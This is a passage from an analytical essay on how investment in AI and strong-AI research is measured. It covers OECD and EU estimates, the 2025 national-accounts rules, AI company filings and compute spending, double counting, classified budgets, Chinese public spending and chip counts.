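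The second check produced the published range of €220 billion to €294 billion. Fonteneau and colleagues multiplied each coefficient by one plus its standard deviation across countries, and then by one minus it. This barely tests the small coefficients, because it changes them very little even when countries differ widely. AI's share of all patents, for example, averages 3.1% with a standard deviation of about 2.4 percentage points, but multiplying a 3% coefficient by 1.024 or 0.976 only moves it to 3.1% or 2.9%. The range for R&D is very narrow for the same reason, even though choosing between patents and publications would move the R&D figure from €11 billion to €56 billion.

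Neither check tests whether spending on AI follows patents. Fonteneau and colleagues say their assumption of a one-for-one relationship may be inaccurate, which would greatly affect the results. The patent data also stop in 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out. The OECD's data page, *Measuring AI investment*, calls the method experimental, which seems right.

### How much of the increase is real?

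The Joint Research Centre used an earlier version of the method, with the same ten items, and estimated that the EU invested between €12.7 billion and €16 billion in AI in 2020 (Evas, Sipinen and colleagues, 2022, *AI Watch*). The OECD's figure for 2023 is 16 to 20 times as large. The two estimates use very different coefficients. In the table, the patent shares for 2020 are worldwide figures and the other shares are averages across countries.

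| AI's share of | Estimate for 2020 | Estimate for 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| ICT patents | 1.31% | 27.9% |
| All patents | 0.2% | 3.1% |
| Computer specialists | 1.05% | 15.6% |
| University programmes | 2.7% | 0.4% |

The estimates of AI's share of ICT patents, 1% and 28%, differ because the studies used different periods and definitions, not because AI grew that much in a few years. Evas and colleagues averaged over long periods, starting in 2000 or 2010, and matched patents against a dictionary of AI terms. Fonteneau and colleagues used recent patents and a broader definition of AI. Applying the older share of 1.31% to the same 2023 spending on data and equipment would have given about €6 billion instead of €95 billion. The share of university programmes fell, however, so a broader definition can't explain all the differences.

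Comparing the two methods for the same year shows how much of the difference between their estimates comes from method rather than growth. The OECD series goes back to 2015, but it excludes the pay of specialists and teachers because their coefficients exist for only one year. Of the eight remaining items, Fonteneau and colleagues give growth rates since 2019 for six. Those six total about €144 billion in 2023, and applying the growth rates backwards gives about €77 billion in 2019. The high estimate by Evas and colleagues implies about €7.8 billion in 2019 for all eight. The newer method therefore gives about ten times as much for 2019, and its total less than doubles over the next four years.

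For R&D, nearly all of the gap comes from the difference in method. The older method gives about €3.9 billion for 2019, and the newer one gives €29.6 billion. By the newer method, AI R&D spending grew by 12.7% over the next four years, less than consumer prices rose.

The measured growth reflects year-to-year changes in the coefficients as well as changes in spending. The OECD series shows investment in data and equipment falling in 2023, and Fonteneau and colleagues attribute this largely to a fall in AI's share of patents. The Joint Research Centre's estimates also changed between editions. Its previous *AI Watch* report put investment in 2019 at €7.9 billion to €9 billion, but the 2022 edition implies €10.6 billion to €12.5 billion for the same year.

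Comparisons between economies are more reliable than the amounts themselves. For R&D plus data and equipment, Evas and colleagues have the United States investing twice as much as the EU in 2020, and Fonteneau and colleagues have it investing 2.4 times as much in 2023, even though the later estimate for the EU is about 14 times as high. Muehlhauser and Sinick saw this advantage in shares, since a generous definition of AI inflates the figures for both economies. Some errors remain, though, because Americans and Europeans have different patent rules and habits.

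### Has the EU met its €20 billion target?

The EU's target for AI investment is little help in judging whether it invests too little, because the OECD's estimates count much more than research. *What gets measured gets managed*, an OECD post on the new estimates, gives the target as €20 billion a year by 2030 and describes it as "largely met in 2023", although the estimate for that year is €257 billion, nearly 13 times the target. By the OECD's method, data and equipment alone came to about €20 billion in 2015, three years before the Commission set the target. In 2023, the AI share of investment in brands, design and organisational know-how would have been enough to meet it even without any AI research.

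The wording of the EU's AI investment target has also changed several times. In April 2018, the European Commission's *Artificial intelligence* announcement called for the EU's public and private sectors to increase investment in "AI research and innovation" by at least €20 billion by the end of 2020. Later that year, the Commission's *Member States and Commission to work together to boost artificial intelligence* set the aim at least €20 billion of public and private investment by the same date, without the phrase about research. A Commission factsheet, *The pivotal role of research and innovation in artificial intelligence policy*, gives €20 billion per year by the end of 2020. The European Court of Auditors read the target as €20 billion in total from 2018 to 2020, then €20 billion in each year of the next decade. Its *EU Artificial intelligence ambition* (2024) judged the investment targets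 "too vague and not updated".

These differences affect whether the EU met its €20 billion target. The figures from Evas and colleagues add up to between €31 billion and €37 billion for 2018 to 2020, so the EU passed €20 billion over three years. By the same figures, annual spending had reached only 64% to 80% of €20 billion by the end of 2020. If the target is €20 billion a year and only R&D counts, the EU met it in 2023 by the OECD's estimate of €33.4 billion. It would have missed the target if the estimate had used patents alone, which gives €11 billion.

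The Commission also set targets for its own AI spending. These results are clearer because the Commission both set the amounts and spent the money, which left the auditors much less to estimate. *EU missed artificial intelligence targets due to Horizon Europe delay, auditors find*, from the news site Science|Business, reports that the Commission nearly reached its €1.5 billion target for 2018 to 2020, then fell €600 million short of its €2 billion target for 2021 and 2022.

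### AI in the national accounts

Better figures may come from the national accounts, the statistics behind a country's GDP. In March 2025 the UN Statistical Commission adopted new rules for them, the 2025 System of National Accounts, which include AI as an asset for the first time. The guidance that Fonteneau and colleagues reproduce defines AI as software that can recognise things, reason, communicate and make predictions in a way that imitates people. AI will appear as a sub-item of computer software.

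Suppose Larkspur builds a model for its own use. It spends $60 million on staff and computing, $25 million on assembling the training data, and $5 million a year on a news feed that the model consults. The $60 million counts as investment in AI. The training data are also an asset, but belong under a separate heading for data. The news feed is a running cost and doesn't count as investment.

Larkspur never sells the model, so there is no market price to record. Statisticians value such a product by adding up what it cost to make, plus a mark-up to bring the total closer to what it might sell for. They disagree about how large the mark-up should be. Fonteneau and colleagues expect this method to give low figures because an AI system may be worth much more than it cost. But cost without the mark-up is the right measure for judging a claim of underfunding, because the claim is about how much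 money goes into research and nobody spent the mark-up.

The first national estimates under the new rules are due by 2029 or 2030, although some countries may publish provisional ones sooner. The OECD's *Investment*, a chapter from 2026, notes that there is still no standard definition of investment in AI as a separate asset, and the OECD does not expect enough countries to have data for comparison before about 2030. Its experimental series ends in 2023, before most of the data centre spending that now dominates the news, but the OECD plans to extend it to 2024 and 2025.

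None of these series separates strong AI from other AI, and the new accounts won't either. A program that transcribes speech fits the accounts' definition, so it would appear on the same line as an AGI. The patent searches cover techniques such as machine learning and pattern recognition, whatever the inventor's goal.

Fundstat would be the easiest to adapt. Someone could search its project summaries for "artificial general intelligence", but this would count projects by stated aim and miss researchers who work on some part of the problem without using the phrase. *Assessing the relevance of R&D funding towards societal goals* (Aristodemou, Appelt and colleagues, 2025) offers a more promising model. It estimates how relevant publicly funded research is to the UN's development goals, using a program trained on researchers' assessments of their own projects. Researchers could assess their work's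 relevance to AGI in the same way, though their answers would depend on what each of them thinks an AGI needs, and the database would still cover only public money. A top-down estimate would need a coefficient for strong AI, and someone would have to decide which patents and papers count as strong AI research before calculating it.

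## How much of an AI company's spending is research?

A company knows what it bought, so its accounts should show research spending more clearly than patents or national statistics do. Most AI companies keep their accounts private, but a company must publish them to sell shares to the public. MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers of language models, published theirs for their Hong Kong listings in January 2026, and Anthropic published its accounts in the autumn.

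### Most research computing happens before the final training run

The quoted cost of an AI model is often the cost of its final training run, which produces the released version. By then, the lab has already paid to run experiments, generate artificial training data and train models that it never releases. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates how much of three companies' R&D compute went to final runs. Denain and Wu wrote it for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing and money behind AI.

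| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | about $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The R&D totals for MiniMax and Z.ai come from their listing documents, and OpenAI's is an earlier Epoch AI estimate. For the Chinese companies, Denain and Wu mostly worked out the cost of the final runs from the number of operations each run needed:

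cost = operations ÷ (chip's peak operations per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that the run achieves, and 3,600 is the number of seconds in an hour. Suppose Larkspur trains a model with 3 × 10²⁴ operations on chips that peak at 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, the figure Denain and Wu use for most models. At 25% utilisation, the run takes about 3.4 million chip-hours and costs $6.7 million at $2 per chip-hour.

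Outsiders rarely know the utilisation or the price. Denain and Wu assumed 15% to 35% utilisation for the main stage of training and a price of $1.50 to $3 an hour, which would put Larkspur's bill between $3.6 million and $16.9 million. They drew values at random 50,000 times to measure the uncertainty. Each draw used the same price and utilisation for every model, so errors in these values could not cancel out across models.

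MiniMax's share is the least certain. About 40% of its estimated training cost comes from one video model, Hailuo 02, which may have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the company's share falls to about 12%, though that is too low because the total still includes the research behind Hailuo. Denain and Wu also give two different ranges for utilisation during reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. Their main text gives 5% to 20%, while their appendix gives 1% to 10%, and the appendix's range would make this stage about three times as expensive.

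The R&D totals have problems too. Z.ai's total covers only fees to outside computing suppliers and leaves out research on its own hardware. A separate table by Epoch AI lists MiniMax's spending on R&D compute as $142 million for the first nine months of 2025. Denain and Wu give a slightly lower figure for the twelve months ending on the same date, so one of the two periods is probably wrong.

Even so, for final runs to make up half of R&D compute, their estimated share would have to be too low by a factor of two at MiniMax, four at Z.ai and five at OpenAI. Adding up the training costs of famous models therefore misses most of the investment in AI research.

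A model that cost little to train is also weak evidence that research costs little. A company behind the leaders can read their papers, train on their models' answers, or learn from their success that an idea works. It can then skip many of the experiments and spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax fits this pattern, and Anthropic has accused it of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude. Z.ai does not fit, since the share it spends on final runs is close to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu think three companies are too few to settle the matter.

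### Anthropic's 2025 spending under different rules

Epoch AI estimated Anthropic's spending from figures reported by the news site The Information. Near the end of 2025, the company expected revenue of $4.5 billion and a loss of $5.2 billion before interest, tax and depreciation, so it must have spent about $9.7 billion. It spent $4.1 billion on training models, which Epoch AI takes to be the cost of R&D compute. Its gross margin was 40%, so serving customers cost 60% of revenue, or $2.7 billion. The remaining $2.9 billion covers staff, offices, marketing and everything else.

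| What counts | $ billion, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Everything that Anthropic spent | 9.7 |
| Everything except the computing that served customers | 7.0 |
| All computing, for research and for customers | 6.8 |
| Spending that revenue did not cover | 5.2 |
| R&D compute | 4.1 |
| Final training runs, at OpenAI's share or MiniMax's | 0.4 to 0.9 |

The first figure is about 25 times the lowest, though all six describe the same company in the same year. Epoch AI calls its Anthropic estimates "somewhat speculative", but better data would not bring the figures much closer together, because they measure different things.

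For most purposes, the best measure of research would be R&D compute plus researchers' pay. Epoch AI could not separate pay from other costs, so this figure is known only to be between $4.1 billion and $7 billion. MiniMax spent 15% of its total on staff, and Z.ai spent 23%. The same shares at Anthropic would be $1.5 billion to $2.2 billion. San Francisco salaries are a good reason to expect more, but staff spending also includes pay for salespeople.

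If spending is counted by stated aim, the total depends on how strictly the aim is read. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the company's purpose as the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI". An accountant who insisted on the words "artificial general intelligence" could put Anthropic's AGI spending at zero, while one who followed GCRI's rule, and accepted research towards something that people consider to be AGI, would probably include all of the company's research. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the company's core business plan as "closing the loop", meaning AI that improves itself, and few strong-AI projects have had a more ambitious aim.

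### What Anthropic's 2026 filings add

Anthropic's filings replace some of this guesswork with figures from its own accounts. Its compute and infrastructure cost $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Downing's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that most of this went to R&D and that an estimated share of less than a third went to serving customers.

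R&D compute therefore cost at least $4.5 billion in six months, more than Epoch AI's figure for all of 2025. If all compute that did not serve customers was used for research, R&D compute cost about $6 billion or more. An R&D line in company accounts normally includes researchers' pay and share awards as well as compute, so the full cost of research was higher.

Compute spending then jumped to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter alone, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. If at least half went to research again, R&D compute spending was running at roughly $20 billion a year.

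Some of the increase came from higher prices. Anthropic spent $5 billion of the quarter's total on short-term contracts, and Rijo quotes the company as saying that this computing "currently costs significantly more" than the same computing under multi-year contracts. If the premium were 50%, for example, the $5 billion would have bought only as much computing as $3.3 billion under a multi-year contract. A critic who looks only at dollars would overestimate the investment in research.

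Anthropic's total expenses have also become a worse measure of its research spending. When a customer buys Claude through a cloud company such as Amazon, Anthropic records the full price as revenue and the cloud company's cut as a marketing cost, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. If the customer pays $100 and Amazon keeps $20, a rule that counts all of a lab's spending includes that $20, even though it paid for neither research nor computing.

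The company's losses are even less useful. The Associated Press's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reported a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of the year, but $94 billion of that was an accounting adjustment on financing agreements. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) put the operating loss at only $1.26 billion, on expenses of $34.5 billion. Revenue of $33.2 billion covered 96% of those expenses.

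Revenue now covers most of Anthropic's spending, whereas in 2025 it covered less than half. Mowshowitz calculates that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand, so most of its investors' money is unspent. A data series based on funds raised could therefore track research spending fairly well for several years and then diverge from it within one year.

### Labs inside larger companies

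Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs publish no accounts like Anthropic's, because their parent companies report for the whole group. Epoch AI has instead tried to estimate how much computing capacity they use. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that DeepMind had between 1 million and 2.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, where one unit is the capacity of an H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. The range is wide because Google does not reveal how it divides its chips among DeepMind, its other AI products and outside customers who rent them.

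That uncertainty amounts to billions of dollars. Renting a million H100s for a year would cost $17.5 billion at $2 an hour each, a price within the range that Denain and Wu use. DeepMind's computing would then cost between $17.5 billion and $43.8 billion. Google designs many of its own chips and probably pays much less than the rental price, but even at half that price the two estimates would differ by about $13 billion, which is more than Anthropic spent in total in 2025.

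Estimating how much of DeepMind's computing goes to research also requires knowing how much of it serves users. If research takes between 50% and 80%, an estimate of 1 million to 2.5 million units for all of DeepMind's computing becomes 500,000 to 2 million for research. The highest estimate is then four times the lowest, up from 2.5 times, and the share of that research that concerns strong AI is still unknown.

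Even when a lab is independent, another company may pay for some of the computing that runs its models. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers. OpenAI used to get 20% of the revenue, but has received none since the two companies renegotiated in April 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. A rule that counts everything a lab spends would assign the cost of this computing to Microsoft, so an estimate of the full cost of running OpenAI's models would have to add it to OpenAI's own spending.

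### When running a model is research

Labs can use the same data centre to run experiments and to serve customers, and can move chips between the two as demand changes. The builder records the cost of the data centre before anyone has decided how to divide its use between them. An outsider needs records of how the lab used the chips to work out how much of that cost went to research.

Those records would be less useful for measuring research spending than they once were, because researchers now use models to do research. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* lists a finding from October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices that customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month. An agent that writes code for an experiment is running a trained model, so its computing counts as inference. An accountant who treated all training as research and all inference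 as serving customers would leave this work out of research spending, and the error grows as researchers rely more on agents.

Anthropic may face the same problem. Rijo quotes a warning in the company's filing that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically faster progress due to AI. If AI does more of the research, more of the research budget will go to inference, and estimates based on training costs will understate research spending by more.

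Valuing the agents' work is also awkward. Suppose Larkspur's researchers use agents that would cost a customer $100 million, but Larkspur spends only $30 million on the chips and electricity. Its research spending is $30 million, and using the customer price would overstate it by $70 million.

### Counting the same money twice

AI companies buy from and invest in each other, so the same money can appear in several companies' accounts. Suppose a cloud company invests $5 billion in Larkspur. Larkspur spends the $5 billion renting computers from the cloud company, which uses $4 billion of it to build the data centre. Adding the $5 billion of private investment, $5 billion of compute spending and $4 billion of capital expenditure gives $14 billion, but that counts the same money more than once. Only $4 billion went into the data centre. If Larkspur uses 60% of its rented computing for research,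 it spent $3 billion on R&D compute.

Double counting of this kind is easy, because the three sums appear in different companies' announcements and often in different years.

Anthropic's $65 billion funding round in May 2026 included $15 billion that large cloud companies had promised earlier, $5 billion of it from Amazon, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Adding the earlier promises to the round would count that $15 billion twice. Amazon also sells computing to Anthropic, so some of Amazon's investment may return to it as payments for computing.

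Computing contracts raise the same difficulty. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* traces Anthropic's purchases through its suppliers' filings. SpaceX discloses a contract worth $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, while Google's much larger contract appears only as part of a backlog of cloud orders worth hundreds of billions. Adding Google's backlog to Anthropic's commitments would count their contract twice. Little of either total has been spent, and by MarketWatch's figures, half of Anthropic's commitments fall due after 2030. The amounts can also change quickly. Rijo found that the commitment to Google's cloud rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion between two filings a week apart.

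### What the industry totals include

The largest figures for AI investment are for capital expenditure, mostly by the cloud companies that build data centres. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) gives a combined total of $140.6 billion for the last quarter of 2025 and $156.1 billion for the first quarter of 2026. In April 2026, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put the biggest cloud companies' expected AI spending for the year at nearly $700 billion. That includes leases and power contracts for future data centres and the upkeep of existing systems. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts AI capital expenditure higher, at close to $1 trillion a year, perhaps because it includes more companies. As its title suggests, users other than frontier labs account for most of the computing.

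OpenAI, which probably had more computing than any other lab at the end of 2025, had committed to spending about $50 billion on it in 2026, according to the AI Chip Users Explorer. That figure is mainly for a year's use of computers, while the cloud companies' $700 billion is for buying assets that last for years, so dividing one by the other wouldn't give OpenAI's share of the boom.

The difference is large when companies are building quickly. A one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. The builder reports the whole $38 billion as capital expenditure during construction. If the data centre lasts five years, it costs about $8.5 billion a year, including running costs. A lab that rented all of it would report roughly that amount plus the owner's profit. The builder's AI spending for a year could therefore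 be four times the lab's, with both figures reported accurately.

Private investment totals count money raised, so they would include money Anthropic hasn't spent and miss most of what Google spends on DeepMind. These totals don't list research separately, so a critic who wants that figure has to look in the accounts of individual labs.

### What researchers want labs to disclose

Two papers from 2026 propose figures that would make those accounts more useful. Both are about the automation of AI research rather than its funding, but studying either topic requires much of the same information. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) recommends that companies track 14 measures. The most relevant to funding are the number of researchers, how the company divides its compute between uses, and the "capital share" of R&D spending, which is roughly the part spent on computers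 instead of people.

Chan and colleagues regard the division of compute and the capital share as fairly straightforward for companies to track. Publishing them is harder, because rivals could learn from them. They therefore suggest that governments set up confidential reporting for both, and perhaps publish only totals for the whole industry. A published total would be enough to test a claim that the industry spends less than some amount on research. Confidential reporting would also help with labs like DeepMind, whose parent company could report the lab's share without revealing it to competitors.

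In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) want companies to disclose how they divide R&D spending among people, data, computing for experiments, and inference used in research. The inference figure would cover the coding agents that training costs leave out. They think companies could feasibly make these figures public.

How a lab divides its research spending matters because a shortage of one input can make the others less useful. Suppose two labs each spend $10 billion on research. One splits the money evenly between people and computing, while the other spends nearly all of it on chips. If people and chips are poor substitutes for each other, the second lab could be short of researchers and may learn much less. Giving it another $1 billion of chips might help very little.

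Cunningham and colleagues also estimate how much AI speeds up its own development. In their model, progress could keep accelerating without more people or chips if a one-point rise on an index of AI ability made AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly calculate that the current effect is about 9%, and they think it has been increasing. If it reached 15%, past spending would become a poor guide to how much further progress would cost.

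These disclosures would most help a critic who thinks that labs spend too little on research of every kind. Even exact spending totals for people, data and computing would not be enough to test Goertzel's complaint that large companies neglect methods such as predictive coding. That would require knowing how much of each total went to anything other than improving transformers.

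## How much strong-AI research could be hidden?

A count of strong-AI research could miss projects that few outsiders know about, even if every frontier lab published a full breakdown of its spending. Companies keep work quiet until they are ready to announce it, and governments classify some of their research. Other research is public, but in a country or language that the people counting never search.

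These gaps affect a total for AI spending in different ways. OpenAI's accounts include the money spent on an unannounced project, even if nobody outside the company has heard of it. Classified spending may not appear in any AI total. Research published in Chinese may be missing at first, but it can be added once somebody reads it.

### Unannounced, classified and overlooked research

Late in 2026, AI models unavailable to the public settled two well-known mathematical problems. The startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem in quantum computing, with an unreleased Anthropic model, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups*. An internal OpenAI model then disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major problem in topology, as GeekRadar reported in *OpenAI's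 four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere*. Outsiders could check the proofs but could learn little from them about what the models cost.

Sometimes a release exposes earlier hidden work. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* gives the example of R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, which showed that the gap between American and Chinese AI was much narrower than it had seemed. DeepSeek had already published a good deal about its earlier models, so people were surprised partly because they hadn't been paying attention.

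The public sometimes learns the total budget for classified work and little else. The Pentagon's request for fiscal year 2027 includes $29.5 billion for an "AI Arsenal" of supercomputers and data centres secure enough for highly classified material, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal*. At Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt, that would pay for about 0.8 gigawatts, less than half of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. The Pentagon wants to replace "scattered clusters" of chips with one planned system, so it was evidently paying for AI computing before a budget line showed the total. Another line, for "sovereign" AI infrastructure, rises from zero to $4.2 billion in one year, according to Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request*. The $29.5 billion may already include it.

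Some of the Chinese military's AI research was public but easy to overlook. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined more than 9,000 requests for AI-related goods and services that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) published in 2023 and 2024. The PLA posted the requests openly, in Chinese, because it wanted bids from companies that had never worked with it. The requests have since disappeared from the web, so a researcher who starts looking now will have trouble finding them. The researchers used a language model to translate the documents, which suggests that language will be less of an obstacle in future.

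Most of the requests had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months. They were for tools to detect ships, recognise faces and help commanders make decisions, among other things. Much of this is narrow AI, so even a complete count of the requests might add little to a total for strong AI. GCRI's surveys found few AGI projects with military ties, but could easily have missed requests like these.

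### The Manhattan Project as a test case

The United States built the atomic bomb in secret during the Second World War, through the Manhattan Project. The project cost about $2 billion, or more than $30 billion in today's money, and employed well over 100,000 people at its peak. Most of them did not know what they were making. Only a few leaders of Congress knew what the money was for. Harry Truman began to look into the project's spending as a senator in 1943, but dropped the inquiry when the Secretary of War asked him to. He learned the details only after he became president in April 1945.

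In 1944, someone who added up published American spending on atomic research would have found very little of the Manhattan Project's money, and might well have concluded that the field was badly underfunded.

The project did leave a trace in scientific journals. In 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist serving as a lieutenant in the Red Army, noticed that articles on nuclear physics had disappeared from recent foreign journals, according to Scientific Russia's short biographical note, *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*. Flyorov had helped discover that uranium nuclei sometimes split on their own, so he knew how active the field had been. He concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin to recommend that the Soviet Union build one too.

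Flyorov was right, but the Kremlin had other evidence. Högselius and Klüppelberg write in *Bomb geographies* that Soviet intelligence reported massive British and American efforts shortly after Germany invaded in June 1941. The missing articles were good evidence that a project existed, but Flyorov couldn't tell from them how much the Americans were spending on it.

Parts of this story apply to AI. A government can hide a large sum inside a much larger budget, and $2 billion was less than 1% of what the United States spent on the war. Thousands of people can work on a project without knowing its purpose. A rival's intelligence service may also know far more than the public, so some governments probably have better figures for hidden AI research than anyone relying on public sources.

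Flyorov's method of inferring secret research from a halt in publication works less well for AI. Academics were publishing heavily on nuclear fission and suddenly stopped in the middle of a war, and there were few innocent explanations. AI companies already hold back results to protect their products, so when a lab stops publishing on a subject, commercial secrecy is the most likely reason.

The physical infrastructure of AI is easier to observe than the Manhattan Project's was. The Manhattan Project built its own plants to make uranium and plutonium, while AI labs mostly depend on chips from a few large companies that report their sales to investors. Commercial satellites also routinely photograph data centres, which was impossible for the uranium plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, in 1944.

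### What could secret budgets contain?

In its most expensive year, the Manhattan Project took about 0.4% of American GDP. The same share today would be roughly $130 billion, more than the United States spends on intelligence. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* puts the government's fiscal year 2026 request for its two intelligence programmes at $115.5 billion. The smaller one, the Military Intelligence Program, received $30.9 billion, and the Pentagon said that all other details would stay classified, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Releases $30.9 Billion Fiscal Year 2026 Military Intelligence Program* (2026). ODNI's *DNI Releases Appropriated Budget Figure For 2025 National Intelligence Program* (2025) gives a total of $73.3 billion for the larger programme in fiscal year 2025, with no breakdown of the classified part.

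These totals limit how much secret AI research the intelligence budget could fund, but the limit is high. Spending 1% of the $115.5 billion on AI research would come to $1.2 billion, and 10% would come to $11.6 billion. The public figures don't indicate which is closer to the actual amount.

The ceiling also leaves out secret military research that the Pentagon does not class as intelligence. The Pentagon requested $1.45 trillion in total for 2027, so a $130 billion project would take 9% of it. A $5 billion project would take about a third of 1%, and the published total could not rule it out.

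### How much does the Chinese government spend?

China's budgets are even less detailed, and some very large estimates have circulated. In 2018 VeraLinn Jamieson, a US Air Force general, put China's total spending on AI systems at $12 billion in 2017 and predicted at least $70 billion by 2020. Her method is not public, and commentators often took the $70 billion to be government research spending.

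*Chinese Public AI R&D Spending* (Acharya and Arnold, 2019), written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), checked such claims against China's published accounts. It took the finance ministry's totals for civilian research in 2018 and estimated AI's share from two funding programmes that publish descriptions of their projects.

- Basic research: $9.4 billion, of which 1% to 3% was for AI.
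- Applied research and development: $53.9 billion, of which 3% to 10% was for AI.

Together these come to between $1.7 billion and $5.7 billion. The range is wide partly because Acharya and Arnold used both a strict and a generous definition of AI. Of 594 projects in one set of funding calls, 22 met the strict definition, which required a mention of AI, intelligent systems or an AI method. 85 projects met the generous definition, which also included robotics, autonomy and "smart" systems.

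Military research needed more guesswork. The ministry's science and technology total included $44.8 billion with no stated purpose. Acharya and Arnold supposed that all of it might be military, that about 60% of it paid for R&D, and that between 1% and 10% of that R&D was for AI. The highest estimate is therefore

$44.8 billion × 0.6 × 0.1 = $2.7 billion

Adding this to the civilian estimate gives $2.0 billion to $8.4 billion for all public AI research. Acharya and Arnold had very low confidence in the exact figures but were fairly sure that China was not spending tens of billions a year. The published totals support their conclusion. By their figures, China's government spent $63.3 billion on all civilian R&D in 2018 and at most about $27 billion on military R&D, so spending $70 billion on AI research would have taken more than three quarters of the total.

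Other researchers doubted that anyone could produce a national estimate. Colvin, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *A Brief Examination of Chinese Government Expenditures on Artificial Intelligence R&D*, looked for non-defence spending comparable with American figures and found just $138 million for 2018. They used the US government's definition of AI R&D, which excludes projects that belong mainly in a neighbouring category such as robotics. They classed 0.7% of the money in one programme as AI, whereas Acharya and Arnold had classed 3% to 13% of it as AI. Only two programmes published enough data to analyse in full, and those made up about 10% of China's non-defence R&D. Colvin and colleagues thought it unlikely that anyone could analyse the other 90% as fully.

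Their objection is serious for the $2.0 billion to $8.4 billion estimate, which assumes that the rest of China's research resembles the part outsiders can read about. It matters much less for the conclusion about $70 billion, which depends only on the overall totals.

In a later study, CSET identified 343 contracts for AI equipment among more than 66,000 PLA procurement records from 2020, and estimated that the PLA probably spends more than $1.6 billion a year on AI-related systems and equipment. This figure is a minimum, and it covers purchases rather than research.

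Recent figures are much larger. According to VoxUkraine's *Control, Innovation, and Billions*, Bank of America projected in June 2025 that spending on AI programmes in China would reach $84 billion to $98 billion, up 48% on 2024, with $56 billion from public funds.

| What the estimate covers | Year | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Non-defence AI R&D comparable with US figures | 2018 | at least $138 million |
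| All public AI R&D, including defence | 2018 | $2.0 billion to $8.4 billion |
| PLA purchases of AI systems and equipment | 2020 | more than $1.6 billion |
| Public spending on AI programmes | 2025 | $56 billion |

Bank of America's figure must include more than central government research spending. China's central government planned to spend about $62 billion on all science and technology in 2026, 10% more than the year before, according to The Star's *China expands tech funding to reinforce innovation ecosystem* (2026). That puts the 2025 budget at about $56 billion, the same as Bank of America's figure for AI alone. The budget also covers every other science, so some of the money Bank of America counted may have come from local governments or state-backed investment funds.

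Those funds, known as guidance funds, are especially easy to overcount. By the end of 2024 they had $1.1 trillion in committed capital, and nearly a quarter of their money had gone to AI-related firms between 2000 and 2023, according to Wang, in *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*. Multiplying these figures gives more than $250 billion, but China may have put less than that into AI because the funds don't always receive the money committed to them. Acharya and Arnold cite reports that the funds had raised no more than a third of their announced targets by late 2018. The funds use the money they do receive to buy shares in companies, which can spend it on factories or salespeople instead of research.

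Guidance funds also invest in one another. A $14 billion national fund launched in 2025 puts money into regional funds, which put it into smaller funds that private investors usually run. Anyone who adds up all three levels may count the same yuan three times.

The security company Recorded Future judged in early 2025 that Chinese government funding for AI probably exceeded American government funding, while private investment in AI companies was far larger in the United States. If so, failing to count China's government funding would distort a comparison between governments much more than it would distort the world total.

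### How many AI chips are unaccounted for?

Any large AI project needs chips, so outsiders can estimate how much research could be hidden by starting from the number of chips sold and subtracting those whose users they know. Chip companies had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Because chips take time to install, about 16 million were running by then if the delay was three months, or about 12 million if it was six.

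In September 2026 Epoch AI published estimates of how much of this computing each of the five leading labs used.

| Lab, December 2025 | Millions of H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25 to 2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01 to 2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84 to 1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61 to 1.64 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55 to 0.70 |
| Total | 6.13 | |

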